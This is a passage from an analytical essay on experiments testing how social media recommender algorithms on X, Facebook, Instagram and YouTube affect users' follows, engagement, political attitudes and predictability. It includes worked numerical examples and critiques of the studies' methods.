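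These results provide little evidence about predictability, and in one simple calculation people become harder to predict after switching to the algorithm, contrary to Russell's argument. Suppose we predict each person's view of Zelenskyy only from which feed they used. Among people who stayed on the chronological feed, 33.4% lacked a positive view of him, so the lowest possible loss is 0.334 × 0.666 = 0.222. Among those who switched to the algorithm, 40.9% did, and the loss rises to 0.242 because the group is closer to an even split. If we also used each person's party, the loss might fall instead, provided Republicans had become more alike.

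Gauthier and colleagues have published their anonymised survey data, so someone could check this by fitting the same kind of model to each group's answers from before the experiment and comparing how well it predicts their later opinions. This would only be a start, because opinions may not become more or less predictable when clicks do.

### What the algorithm showed people

Some participants also ran a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds. Posts in the algorithmic feed had an average of 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed. The mix of posts was different too:

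| Share of posts | Chronological feed | Algorithmic feed |
|---|---|---|
| From news organisations | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| From political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| From entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |
| Conservative | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal | 32.0% | 33.0% |

The sample had more than twice as many Democrats as Republicans, and liberal posts outnumbered conservative ones in both feeds. But the algorithm raised the share of conservative posts by about a fifth, after adjustment for differences between users, and barely raised the share of liberal ones. It also cut posts from news organisations by more than half. The shift in opinion might therefore be partly due to people seeing less news, as well as more posts from activists.

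This experiment compared two complete feeds, so we can't tell from it why X's algorithm favoured these posts. Accurate predictions of what people respond to, the weights X gave to each type of response and deliberate choices by the company could all have contributed. People who switched to the algorithm also became more engaged, by 0.14 standard deviations. A company that chose the feed with higher engagement would therefore keep the algorithm, and users' opinions would change as a by-product.

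Elon Musk had bought the company several months before the experiment, but the tilt predates his purchase. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021) used an earlier, long-running experiment that kept nearly two million active accounts on a chronological feed. In six of the seven countries studied, the algorithm amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left. Musk's ownership may still have strengthened the tilt.

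The gain in engagement may also depend on when researchers measure it. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) estimates that if X had shown people a chronological feed, their engagement with accounts would have fallen on average, in line with Gauthier and colleagues' result, but risen in about a third of the months. A seven-week experiment could therefore easily take place during an unusual period.

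### How a follow outlasts the feed

The accounts people chose to follow may explain why switching the algorithm on had an effect and switching it off did not. The algorithmic feed includes posts from accounts that a user doesn't follow. If she likes one of these posts and follows its author, the author's later posts appear in her chronological feed, even after she switches the algorithm off. She chose to follow the account, but the algorithm influenced her choice. The follow also adds to the posts that the "For You" algorithm can pick from, so the influence continues whichever feed she uses.

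A few new follows can make a large difference to a chronological feed. Suppose a user follows 100 accounts that each post once a day, and 15 of them are conservative. She then follows three conservative activists who each post four times a day. Her chronological feed now has 112 posts a day, 27 of them conservative, so the conservative share has risen from 15% to 24%.

Gauthier and colleagues found evidence for both parts of this process. Among people who started on the chronological feed, 11.7% of those who switched to the algorithm followed a conservative account by the end, compared with 8.0% of those who didn't switch. The difference was clearest for accounts of conservative activists, and follows of liberal accounts did not differ significantly. The share of posts from conservative accounts in the switchers' chronological feeds was also 9 percentage points higher, an increase of 60%.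 The two groups' feeds had not differed in this way before the experiment.

That increase may be an overestimate. It comes from the small number of people who ran the extension at the end of the study, and it is hard to reconcile with the data on follows. An increase of 9 points, or 60%, implies that conservative accounts supplied about 24% of the switchers' chronological posts, yet only about 12% of switchers followed any such account. Reposts by other accounts and differences between the two samples may explain some of the gap.

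Nobody has yet observed the whole sequence in the same people. When Gauthier and colleagues surveyed the people who had switched the algorithm on, those people were still assigned to it, and the researchers did not then ask them to switch back. The evidence that people's follows persist comes from the other experiment, in which people who switched the algorithm off kept following much the same kinds of account.

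The people in the two experiments also differed from the start. Those who had chosen the chronological feed were older and more educated, and used X more for news. Adjusting for these differences didn't remove the asymmetry, but Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control, could contribute to it. A follow-up study could turn the algorithmic feed on and then off again for the same people, and ask a random half of them to unfollow the accounts they had followed while it was on. If only that half's views moved back, the new follows would be the likely reason the other half's views hadn't.

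The user's list of follows stores the change, so this kind of persistence requires neither retraining nor selection. It also complicates A/B tests, because users keep their follows when they move to a new test group. When people have already used an algorithm for years, comparing those who keep it with those who lose it will therefore tend to understate its effect on them.

A user may follow a new account because she has just discovered it, not because her tastes have changed. The follow also gives the recommender more information about her, so its predictions may improve even if she responds to any given post as she did before.

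### Moving hostile posts up or down

A more targeted experiment changed the position of only one kind of post. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, altered people's feeds on X without the company's permission or help. The method, which they first described in a preprint, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), works like this:

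1. A participant opens the "For You" feed in a desktop browser, and an extension intercepts the posts before they appear.
2. A large language model checks each political post for eight attitudes, such as hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisanship. A post that expresses at least four of them counts as hostile.
3. For some participants, the extension moves the hostile posts far down the feed. For others, it inserts extra ones taken from other participants' feeds.
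4. The participant sees the altered feed after a delay of about three seconds.

In the summer of 2024, during the presidential campaign, 1,256 American Democrats and Republicans completed the study. Everyone's feed stayed the same for three days. For the next seven, the experiment changed some participants' feeds, while comparison groups kept their original ones. The day after that, everyone rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

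People who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.11 degrees warmer than their comparison group (95% interval 0.15 to 4.06), and those who saw more ended up 2.48 degrees colder (95% interval 0.17 to 4.79). Piccardi and colleagues estimate that each change is as large as three years of the long-term rise in hostility between American parties, or slightly larger. Three quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, which makes it less likely that they gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

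Nobody knows how long the change in feelings lasted, because the last survey was the day after the experiment. Some effects seem to have been brief. In short surveys inside the feed, people who saw more hostile posts reported feeling 4 to 5 points angrier and sadder at that moment, on a 100-point scale. But in the final survey, when people reported their emotions over the week, the differences were not significant.

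Gauthier and colleagues found no effect on affective polarisation in seven weeks, while this experiment found one in a week. The most likely reason is that this experiment's treatment was stronger. Its extension cut exposure to hostile posts by 91%, whereas switching X's algorithm on or off changed the political mix of the feed by only a few percentage points.

The extension didn't change X's predictions or weights, so the experiment shows that hostile posts affect people's feelings, but not why a recommender would show them. About 11% of the posts in participants' original feeds were hostile, and we can't tell from the experiment whether a chronological feed would have contained fewer.

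Whether a company would keep the feed with fewer hostile posts depends on its results in an A/B test. The preprint reports no statistically significant effect on engagement, and Piccardi and colleagues infer that any effect would be small. But the raw differences are all in the same direction. People who saw fewer hostile posts liked 4.15% of the posts they viewed, against 4.96% in their comparison group, a fall of 16%. If that difference is real, a platform with millions of users would detect it at once, and a company that selected for likes would reject the feed with fewer hostile posts.

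The same tool could help answer the question about predictability. One version already inserts posts from a shared pool at random positions, so researchers could use it to show two groups the same test posts.

### When a correct prediction conflicts with the user's values

A recommender can also fill a feed with posts that people object to while predicting their behaviour perfectly. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, suggest that this has happened on X because of replies. In September and October 2024, they used a browser extension to collect the "For You" and "Following" feeds of 715 American users, without altering them, and compared the posts with the users' stated values.

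The comparison uses 19 values from a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, including caring, tradition and the preservation of nature. A language model labelled the values expressed in each post. Epstein and colleagues then looked only at posts from accounts that people followed and estimated how much each value raised or lowered a post's chance of appearing in the "For You" feed. X tended to promote posts that expressed tradition, security or obedience to rules, and to demote posts that expressed caring or dependability.

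They measured the match with users' own values by rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists put the values in the same order, −1 if the order is reversed and 0 if the orders are unrelated.

| Compared with users' stated values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts from accounts they followed | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Values the algorithm amplified | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Posts they reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
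| Posts they liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts they replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People followed accounts that broadly shared their values, but the algorithm tended to select the posts that fitted those values less well. A replication found a similar correlation for Democrats (−0.20) and a slight positive one for Republicans (0.04). The correlations are weak, but the gap between the parties appeared both times.

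Replies are the proposed cause because people often reply to posts they dislike. Replies made up only 6.8% of the engagement in the study, but Twitter's 2023 formula gave a predicted reply 27 times the weight of a predicted like.

An invented example shows how this could work. Suppose a user has a 20% chance of liking a post from a charity she admires and a 0.5% chance of replying to it. She has a 1% chance of liking a post from a politician she can't stand and a 4% chance of replying to tell him so. If the recommender predicts all four chances exactly and only likes and replies count, the 2023 weights give these scores:

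charity: 13.5 × 0.005 + 0.5 × 0.20 ≈ 0.17

politician: 13.5 × 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.01 ≈ 0.55

The politician comes first by a wide margin. More accurate predictions wouldn't change this, because the predictions have no errors. X reduced the reply weight to 5.0 in August 2026, but if the like weight is still 0.5, the politician would still lead by about 0.21 to 0.13. The charity comes first only if the reply weight falls below about 2.7.

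Michael Bernstein, one of the researchers, says in Stanford HAI's *Your For You algorithm disagrees with you* that platforms misinterpret all engagement as a desire for more of the same. In this example, the company built that misinterpretation into the weights by treating a reply as a good sign whatever its tone.

Epstein and colleagues propose a feedback loop in which people reply to posts that offend them, the algorithm learns from the replies and shows more such posts, and people reply to those as well. The number of angry replies can grow this way without any change in the user. But if she always replies to 4% of the politician's posts, an accurate model will keep predicting 4% and the ranking will stop changing. For the loop to keep escalating, something else must change, such as her chance of replying rising each time she argues. The study didn't measure whether that happens.

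Epstein and colleagues say that future work must test the reply explanation causally. They also had few replies to study. They recorded 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people, so if 6.8% of these were replies, the result is based on about 65 replies. And they appear to have compared each person's values with a single list of amplified values for all users. If so, the gap between the parties could arise even if X promoted the same widely popular posts to everyone, since they found that popular posts fitted Republicans' values better. The gap therefore wouldn't show that the algorithm learned different things about Democrats and Republicans.

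Choices by X could also have contributed. Timothy Graham, of Queensland University of Technology, and Mark Andrejevic found a sudden jump in engagement with Musk's posts after 13 July 2024, two months before Epstein and colleagues collected their data. X might have changed its ranking then, but Musk also endorsed Trump that month, which could have brought him more attention anyway.

A more basic difficulty with judging a feed by a person's values is that someone who cares deeply about nature may still come to X for the arguments. It helps to ask people about the posts themselves, as *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* did. Users only slightly preferred tweets chosen by Twitter's engagement-based ranking to those in a chronological feed, and they were less likely to prefer the political tweets it chose. Twitter's A/B tests had found that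 the same ranking made people spend more time on the platform.

An earlier study, *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems*, found that for 51 far-left participants, the recommender amplified posts by about 22% if they came from far-left accounts the participants followed. This finding and that of Epstein and colleagues could both be true, though they seem to conflict, because a political ally's angriest post may express few of the reader's values.

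If people's stated values are the right standard, a platform could rank by them directly. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes controls that let users set a weight for each of Schwartz's values. In experiments with 141 and 250 people, users could build feeds that reflected their values, and these feeds differed substantially from engagement-based feeds. The platform would still need accurate labels for posts, but it would not have to guess what an angry reply means.

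### X's change to the reply predictor

X appears to accept much of this diagnosis. On 13 July 2026, Nikita Bier, who has led product at X, announced what he called a small tweak to show people's posts more often to "mutuals" (accounts that follow each other). According to Engadget's *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow*, he said the algorithm had lacked information about mutuals, which had made the replies to people's posts feel like a battleground with strangers.

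He went further on 18 August, the day after Epstein and colleagues published their paper. In a post quoted in Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats*, he wrote that the reply predictor had been the largest source of "ragebait" and that X had known that angry replies caused people to see more of it. He said that in July the company had given the predictor a fifteenfold boost for friends' posts, and that this had reduced ragebait by an order of magnitude. Engadget's reporter had not noticed an improvement, and no independent measurement has confirmed one.

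X can see its own logs, so Bier's admission is better evidence that the company treated angry replies as a sign of interest than anything outsiders could infer from 65 replies. But he gave no details of how X measured ragebait, and nothing he said confirms that Democrats saw more of it or that anyone's values or tastes had changed.

In the invented example, the boost would have a large effect if it multiplied the reply part of the score. Suppose a friend's post has the same chances as the charity's, 20% for a like and 0.5% for a reply. Under the 2023 weights, its score rises from 0.17 to

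15 × 13.5 × 0.005 + 0.5 × 0.20 ≈ 1.11,

which puts it well above the politician's 0.55. The politician's own score stays the same, so he still comes first on a day when no friends have posted. The charity gets no boost unless it follows the user back. And a friend's post that starts an argument gains from the boost too.

Researchers could repeat Epstein and colleagues' measurements after the July change. If the mismatch with users' values had shrunk, the reply explanation would look stronger, but they couldn't credit the July change alone, because X has also rebuilt its prediction model and cut the reply weight since 2024.

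## Experiments on Facebook, Instagram and YouTube

The experiments on X found political effects within weeks, but larger experiments on Facebook and Instagram changed people's feeds for three months and found almost none. Academics and Meta, which owns both platforms, ran these larger experiments during the 2020 US presidential election and published the first results in 2023.

Meta could not block publication, and the lead academics had the final say over the analysis. Michael Wagner, who evaluated the collaboration, called the studies rigorous. But he said that Meta had set the agenda in ways that affected the researchers' independence, as Iyer (2023) reports in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*.

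### Three changes to the feed

In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one for a random group of users on Facebook and Instagram. About 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram took part (Princeton SPIA, 2023). The chronological group spent much less time on the platforms, and Iyer reports that they spent 36% more time on TikTok and 20% more on YouTube.

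Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, kept the algorithm but moved posts from politically like-minded friends, pages and groups down the feed. They moved them as far as they could without leaving some people with almost nothing to read. In a third experiment, researchers removed every post that someone had reshared. The table shows where people's Facebook posts came from in each case:

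| Source | Usual feed | Chronological feed | No reshares | Like-minded sources moved down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politically like-minded | 53.7% | 48.1% | 51.1% | 36.2% |
| Opposite leaning | 20.7% | 18.7% | 19.7% | 27.9% |

None of the three experiments detected a change in polarisation. The chronological feed had no significant effect on hostility towards the other party, division over issues, knowledge of the election or turnout. The Facebook and Instagram samples were each large enough to detect an effect on hostility of about 0.03 standard deviations, which would move an average person to roughly the 51st percentile of the comparison group.

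Nyhan and colleagues report their uncertainty in the most detail. They followed 23,377 people from 24 September to 23 December 2020 and measured eight kinds of attitude after the election, including hostility to the other party, extremity and belief in false claims. Seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 standard deviations of zero. The eighth, for voting and views of the candidates, was 0.056, with a range of 0.001 to 0.111. They rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on any of the eight. None of their 272 estimates for particular groups, such as people with strong ideologies, was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

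A later paper on the same election, *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, reports an experiment with 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users that tested removing political advertisements for six weeks. Removing them had no detectable effect on polarisation, knowledge or turnout either.

These results seem to conflict with those of Piccardi and colleagues, who changed X users' feelings in a week by moving only hostile posts. This may be because Nyhan and colleagues hardly changed the amount of hostile content. Posts that Facebook classified as uncivil fell from 3.15% to 2.81% of what people saw. However, the chronological feed cut uncivil content on Facebook by almost half but had no measurable effect on attitudes. It also showed people more political content and over two-thirds more content from untrustworthy sources, so its effects may have partly cancelled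 each other out.

Nyhan and colleagues also found that people engaged with a larger share of the like-minded posts they still saw. They take this as a sign that people seek out content they agree with. But the algorithm may have kept the most appealing like-minded posts near the top and moved the dull ones out of sight, which would raise the engagement rate without any extra effort by users.

### Emergency changes to the algorithm

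Meta was changing Facebook's usual feed while these experiments ran. Around the election, it introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" measures to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) argue that these changes undermine the conclusions of the chronological-feed study, which didn't report the measures.

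Guess and colleagues found that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. Using a different Meta dataset, Bagchi and colleagues found that the untrustworthy share of news views on Facebook fell by about 24% between 3 November 2020 and 8 March 2021. Much of the algorithm's apparent advantage could therefore have come from the emergency measures.

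A rough calculation shows how much. Set the untrustworthy share of the chronological feed at 100, so that the algorithmic feed's share is 59.1. The emergency period covers 51 of the experiment's 91 days. If the measures cut the algorithmic share by 24% on those days and left the chronological feed alone, the algorithmic share without them would have been about

59.1 / (40/91 + 51/91 × 0.76) ≈ 68.

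The algorithm's advantage would then shrink from 41% to about 32%. This estimate could be too high or too low, because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently and Meta has never published when most of the measures took effect. A surge of election rumours may also have affected the figures.

*Science*, which published the original study, printed the criticism with an editorial. The editorial said Meta's emergency efforts might have influenced the paper's conclusions, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*. Meta had cited the paper to support its claim that Facebook doesn't polarise Americans. In their reply, Guess and colleagues acknowledged that the comparison feed had changed during the experiment and that this might limit how far the results apply elsewhere.

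Because people were randomly assigned, this is still a fair comparison of the two feeds they had that autumn, but it doesn't show what Facebook's algorithm does in an ordinary year. The criticism affects the findings about exposure more than those about attitudes, since the chronological group saw far more untrustworthy content and its attitudes still didn't measurably change. However, if the ordinary algorithm is more polarising than the emergency version, none of these experiments would have detected that.

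Bagchi and colleagues warn that a company that knew it was being studied could improve its feed during the study, because platforms don't register changes to their algorithms in advance the way researchers register their plans.

### Bots that copy real viewers

Outside researchers can't assign YouTube's users to a different recommender, so many have sent bots to the site instead. For *YouTube's recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States*, researchers created 360 accounts and gave each the viewing habits of one of six political groups. Such an audit records what YouTube recommends to an invented viewer, but it doesn't show what a similar person would have watched without the recommendations.

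Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, built that comparison into their design:

1. From the browsing records of a large American panel, take 120 YouTube videos that one person watched in a row.
2. Have four bots, each with its own account, watch the first 60. YouTube now has the same information about all four.
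3. Have one bot go on to watch the person's other 60 videos.
4. Have the other three follow rules for 60 videos. One always plays the top video in the sidebar, one picks at random from the sidebar, and one picks at random from the homepage.
5. Score each video by the political leaning of its channel, and compare the averages.

The researchers define the user's "preference" as the first bot's average minus a rule-following bot's average. A positive number means the person watched more partisan videos than the recommender alone would have supplied.

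They did this for 125 people, of whom 93 watched a lot of far-right content and 32 watched almost only centrist content. For the centrists, the bots that followed recommendations watched much the same kind of material as the bot that copied the person. For the far-right viewers, the bots that followed recommendations watched more moderate material than the copying bot, and the gap was widest for the heaviest viewers. The videos did not become steadily more extreme as the bots followed more recommendations, contrary to the popular idea of a "rabbit hole".

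In another experiment, bots with a far-right viewing history switched to watching videos from a centrist's history. Far-right videos almost disappeared from the sidebar after 30 to 40 videos. The homepage changed more slowly, especially for bots with a longer far-right history, and still showed a few far-right videos after the bots had watched 90.

However, picking at random from the sidebar is a poor model of how people choose. Suppose the sidebar lists 30 videos, of which 27 have a partisan score of 0 and three have a score of 0.3. A bot that picks at random averages 0.03. A viewer who always picks one of the three averages 0.3, so the method attributes the difference of 0.27 to her preference, although the recommender supplied every video she watched. The experiment is good evidence that YouTube doesn't push passive viewers towards extremes, but weaker evidence that it doesn't help people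 find extreme videos when they are looking for them.

The results also apply only to YouTube after 2019, when it changed its algorithm to recommend less of what it calls borderline content. Hosseinmardi and colleagues had no data from phones, and they compressed months of viewing into two or three days.

### A video site with altered recommendations

Bots have no opinions to change. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, therefore built a site that looked like YouTube and recruited people to use it. Their first three studies worked like this:

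1. Participants answer questions about gun control or the minimum wage. The researchers use the answers to divide them into liberals, moderates and conservatives.
2. About a week later, each participant watches a first video on the issue. Liberals and conservatives get one from their own side, and moderates get one from a randomly chosen side.
3. The site offers four more videos, drawn from YouTube's real recommendations. In the balanced version, two share the slant of the last video and two oppose it. In the slanted version, three share it and one opposes it.
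4. The participant picks one, and the process repeats until she has watched up to five videos.
5. She answers the questions about the issue again.

The average session lasted 23 minutes. The slanted version led liberals to choose liberal videos 6 percentage points more often than the balanced version did, and led conservatives to choose them 12 points less often.

A viewer with no preferences would produce a gap of this size. If she picks at random from the recommendations in the slanted version, the chance that her next video shares the first video's slant is 75%. For the three choices after that, it is 62.5%, 56.3% and 53.1%, because each set of recommendations is based on the video she has just watched, not the first one. The average is 61.7%, against 50% in the balanced version. The recommendations could therefore explain the whole change in what people watched, even if their tastes stayed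 the same.

Opinions barely changed. The studies could reliably detect shifts of 0.02 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). In the third study, slanted recommendations made conservatives more conservative by 0.03, and moderates who had started with a conservative video by 0.05. Nearly all the other effects on opinion were statistically indistinguishable from zero. The choice of first video slightly shifted moderates' opinions when slanted recommendations followed it, so the method could detect persuasion.

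In a fourth study, Liu and colleagues tested the rabbit hole effect directly by showing people fixed series of videos about the minimum wage that either stayed equally extreme or grew more extreme. The increase in extremity made no detectable difference to opinions, though moderates again moved slightly towards the side whose videos they saw.

Liu and colleagues recruited 8,883 people in all, which they think is close to the limit for studies that take so much of each person's time. They say they can't rule out effects of long exposure or effects on a small group of susceptible people.

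### How much existing demand explains

The best case against blaming recommenders is that people mostly watch what they already wanted to watch. In Hosseinmardi and colleagues' experiment, far-right viewers chose more partisan videos than YouTube would have played them. Earlier studies of real browsing that they review found that people's viewing of radical videos on YouTube correlated with what they read elsewhere and didn't increase over a session. When the right-wing social network Parler shut down, its users found similar material on other sites. Politics is also a small part of most feeds. Nyhan and colleagues found that it made up 6.9% of what the median American user saw on Facebook.

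Liu and colleagues' data suggest weaker demand for videos from one's own side. Participants chose such videos only 4 to 5 percentage points more often than they would have at random, which is less than the effect of slanting the recommendations. The difference may be small partly because people couldn't always tell a video's slant from its thumbnail. The site also offered videos on only one political issue, whereas someone on YouTube can switch from politics to football. Still, the experiment shows that what people watch can depend a good deal on what a site offers, even when they are free to choose.

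As at Netflix, though, past recommendations may have helped form the tastes people brought to the experiment, and the bots measured only what YouTube's recommender would recommend next. The results are therefore strong evidence against the claim that today's YouTube leads ordinary viewers to extremes, but much weaker evidence against the claim that YouTube helped shape what they now want.

### Effects too slow for a trial

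A three-month experiment may be too short for another reason, which some arithmetic can make clear. Suppose that a feed makes people more hostile to the other party by 0.005 standard deviations a month. What happens over ten years depends on how much of the accumulated effect fades each month:

| Fades each month | After 3 months | After 1 year | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.015 | 0.060 | 0.60 |
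| 10% | 0.014 | 0.036 | 0.05 |
| 50% | 0.009 | 0.010 | 0.01 |

The experiment by Nyhan and colleagues could detect an effect on hostility as small as about 0.019 standard deviations. It would probably have missed all three of these effects, although the first becomes very large and the third never matters.

Hostility between American parties rose too slowly for such a trial to detect. It increased by about 1.1 standard deviations between 1978 and 2020, or 0.026 a year. Suppose, unrealistically, that Facebook had caused all of that increase and that an experiment removed its influence completely. Nyhan and colleagues surveyed people on average about nine weeks into the experiment, when the groups would have differed by less than 0.005 standard deviations. They would have needed roughly sixteen times as many people to detect that difference.

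This arithmetic doesn't show that the effect exists. Hostility was rising long before Facebook, and between 1996 and 2012 it rose most among the groups least likely to use the internet. Other countries have the same platforms and show no consistent rise. Nyhan and colleagues also point out that the effects of persuasion are often temporary, which would put them near the bottom of the table.

To find out whether an effect accumulates, researchers would need to keep the same groups on different feeds for a year or more and survey them repeatedly. In the example, a one-year trial as large and precise as Nyhan and colleagues' should detect the first two effects and miss the third. After two years the first would have reached 0.12 and the second 0.046, so researchers could tell them apart. Another survey some months after everyone returned to the same feed would measure how fast the effect fades.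 Twitter's long-running chronological group of nearly two million accounts would have been ideal for this if anyone had surveyed its members about their views.

Studying new users would be especially informative, because everyone in the 2020 experiments already had a Facebook or Instagram account. Nyhan and colleagues found no sign that their results differed by age or by how long people had used Facebook. That is only weak evidence against effects that build up over time, because they measured what happens when long-time users see less like-minded content, not the effects of having seen it for years. They also warn that reducing such content might not undo the effect of increasing it.

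Even a long trial on individuals would miss changes that reach everyone. If politicians adopt a harsher tone because it does well on Facebook, people in both the treatment and control groups hear it, and so do people who have never used Facebook. To detect this, researchers would have to compare regions or countries that received a feed, or a change to one, at different times. Such comparisons are less precise because regions differ in many other ways.

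### Attitudes, diets and predictability

People could become more predictable even when a study finds no change in their political attitudes, because most of what they see on Facebook has nothing to do with politics. For example, someone's interest in cooking videos could become much easier to predict while her views on gun control stayed the same.

An average can also stay the same while individuals change. Suppose two people each click on half of the cooking videos they see and half of the travel videos. Later one clicks on 90% of the cooking videos and 10% of the travel videos, and the other does the reverse. Their combined click rate on each topic is still 50%, but the lowest possible loss in predicting them has fallen from 0.25 to 0.09. Nyhan and colleagues would have noticed such a change in political views, because they measured how extreme those views were. None of these experiments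 included a similar measure for other interests.

The bot experiments can't show whether recommendations change how predictable viewers are either, because the bots follow a script instead of reacting to what they are shown. They only measure how YouTube's recommendations respond to a viewer. Liu and colleagues observed real people's choices, but the two versions of their site offered different sets of videos, and each person made at most four choices.

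Meta was in a better position to measure predictability because it could have shown every group the same test posts after the experiments ended in December 2020.
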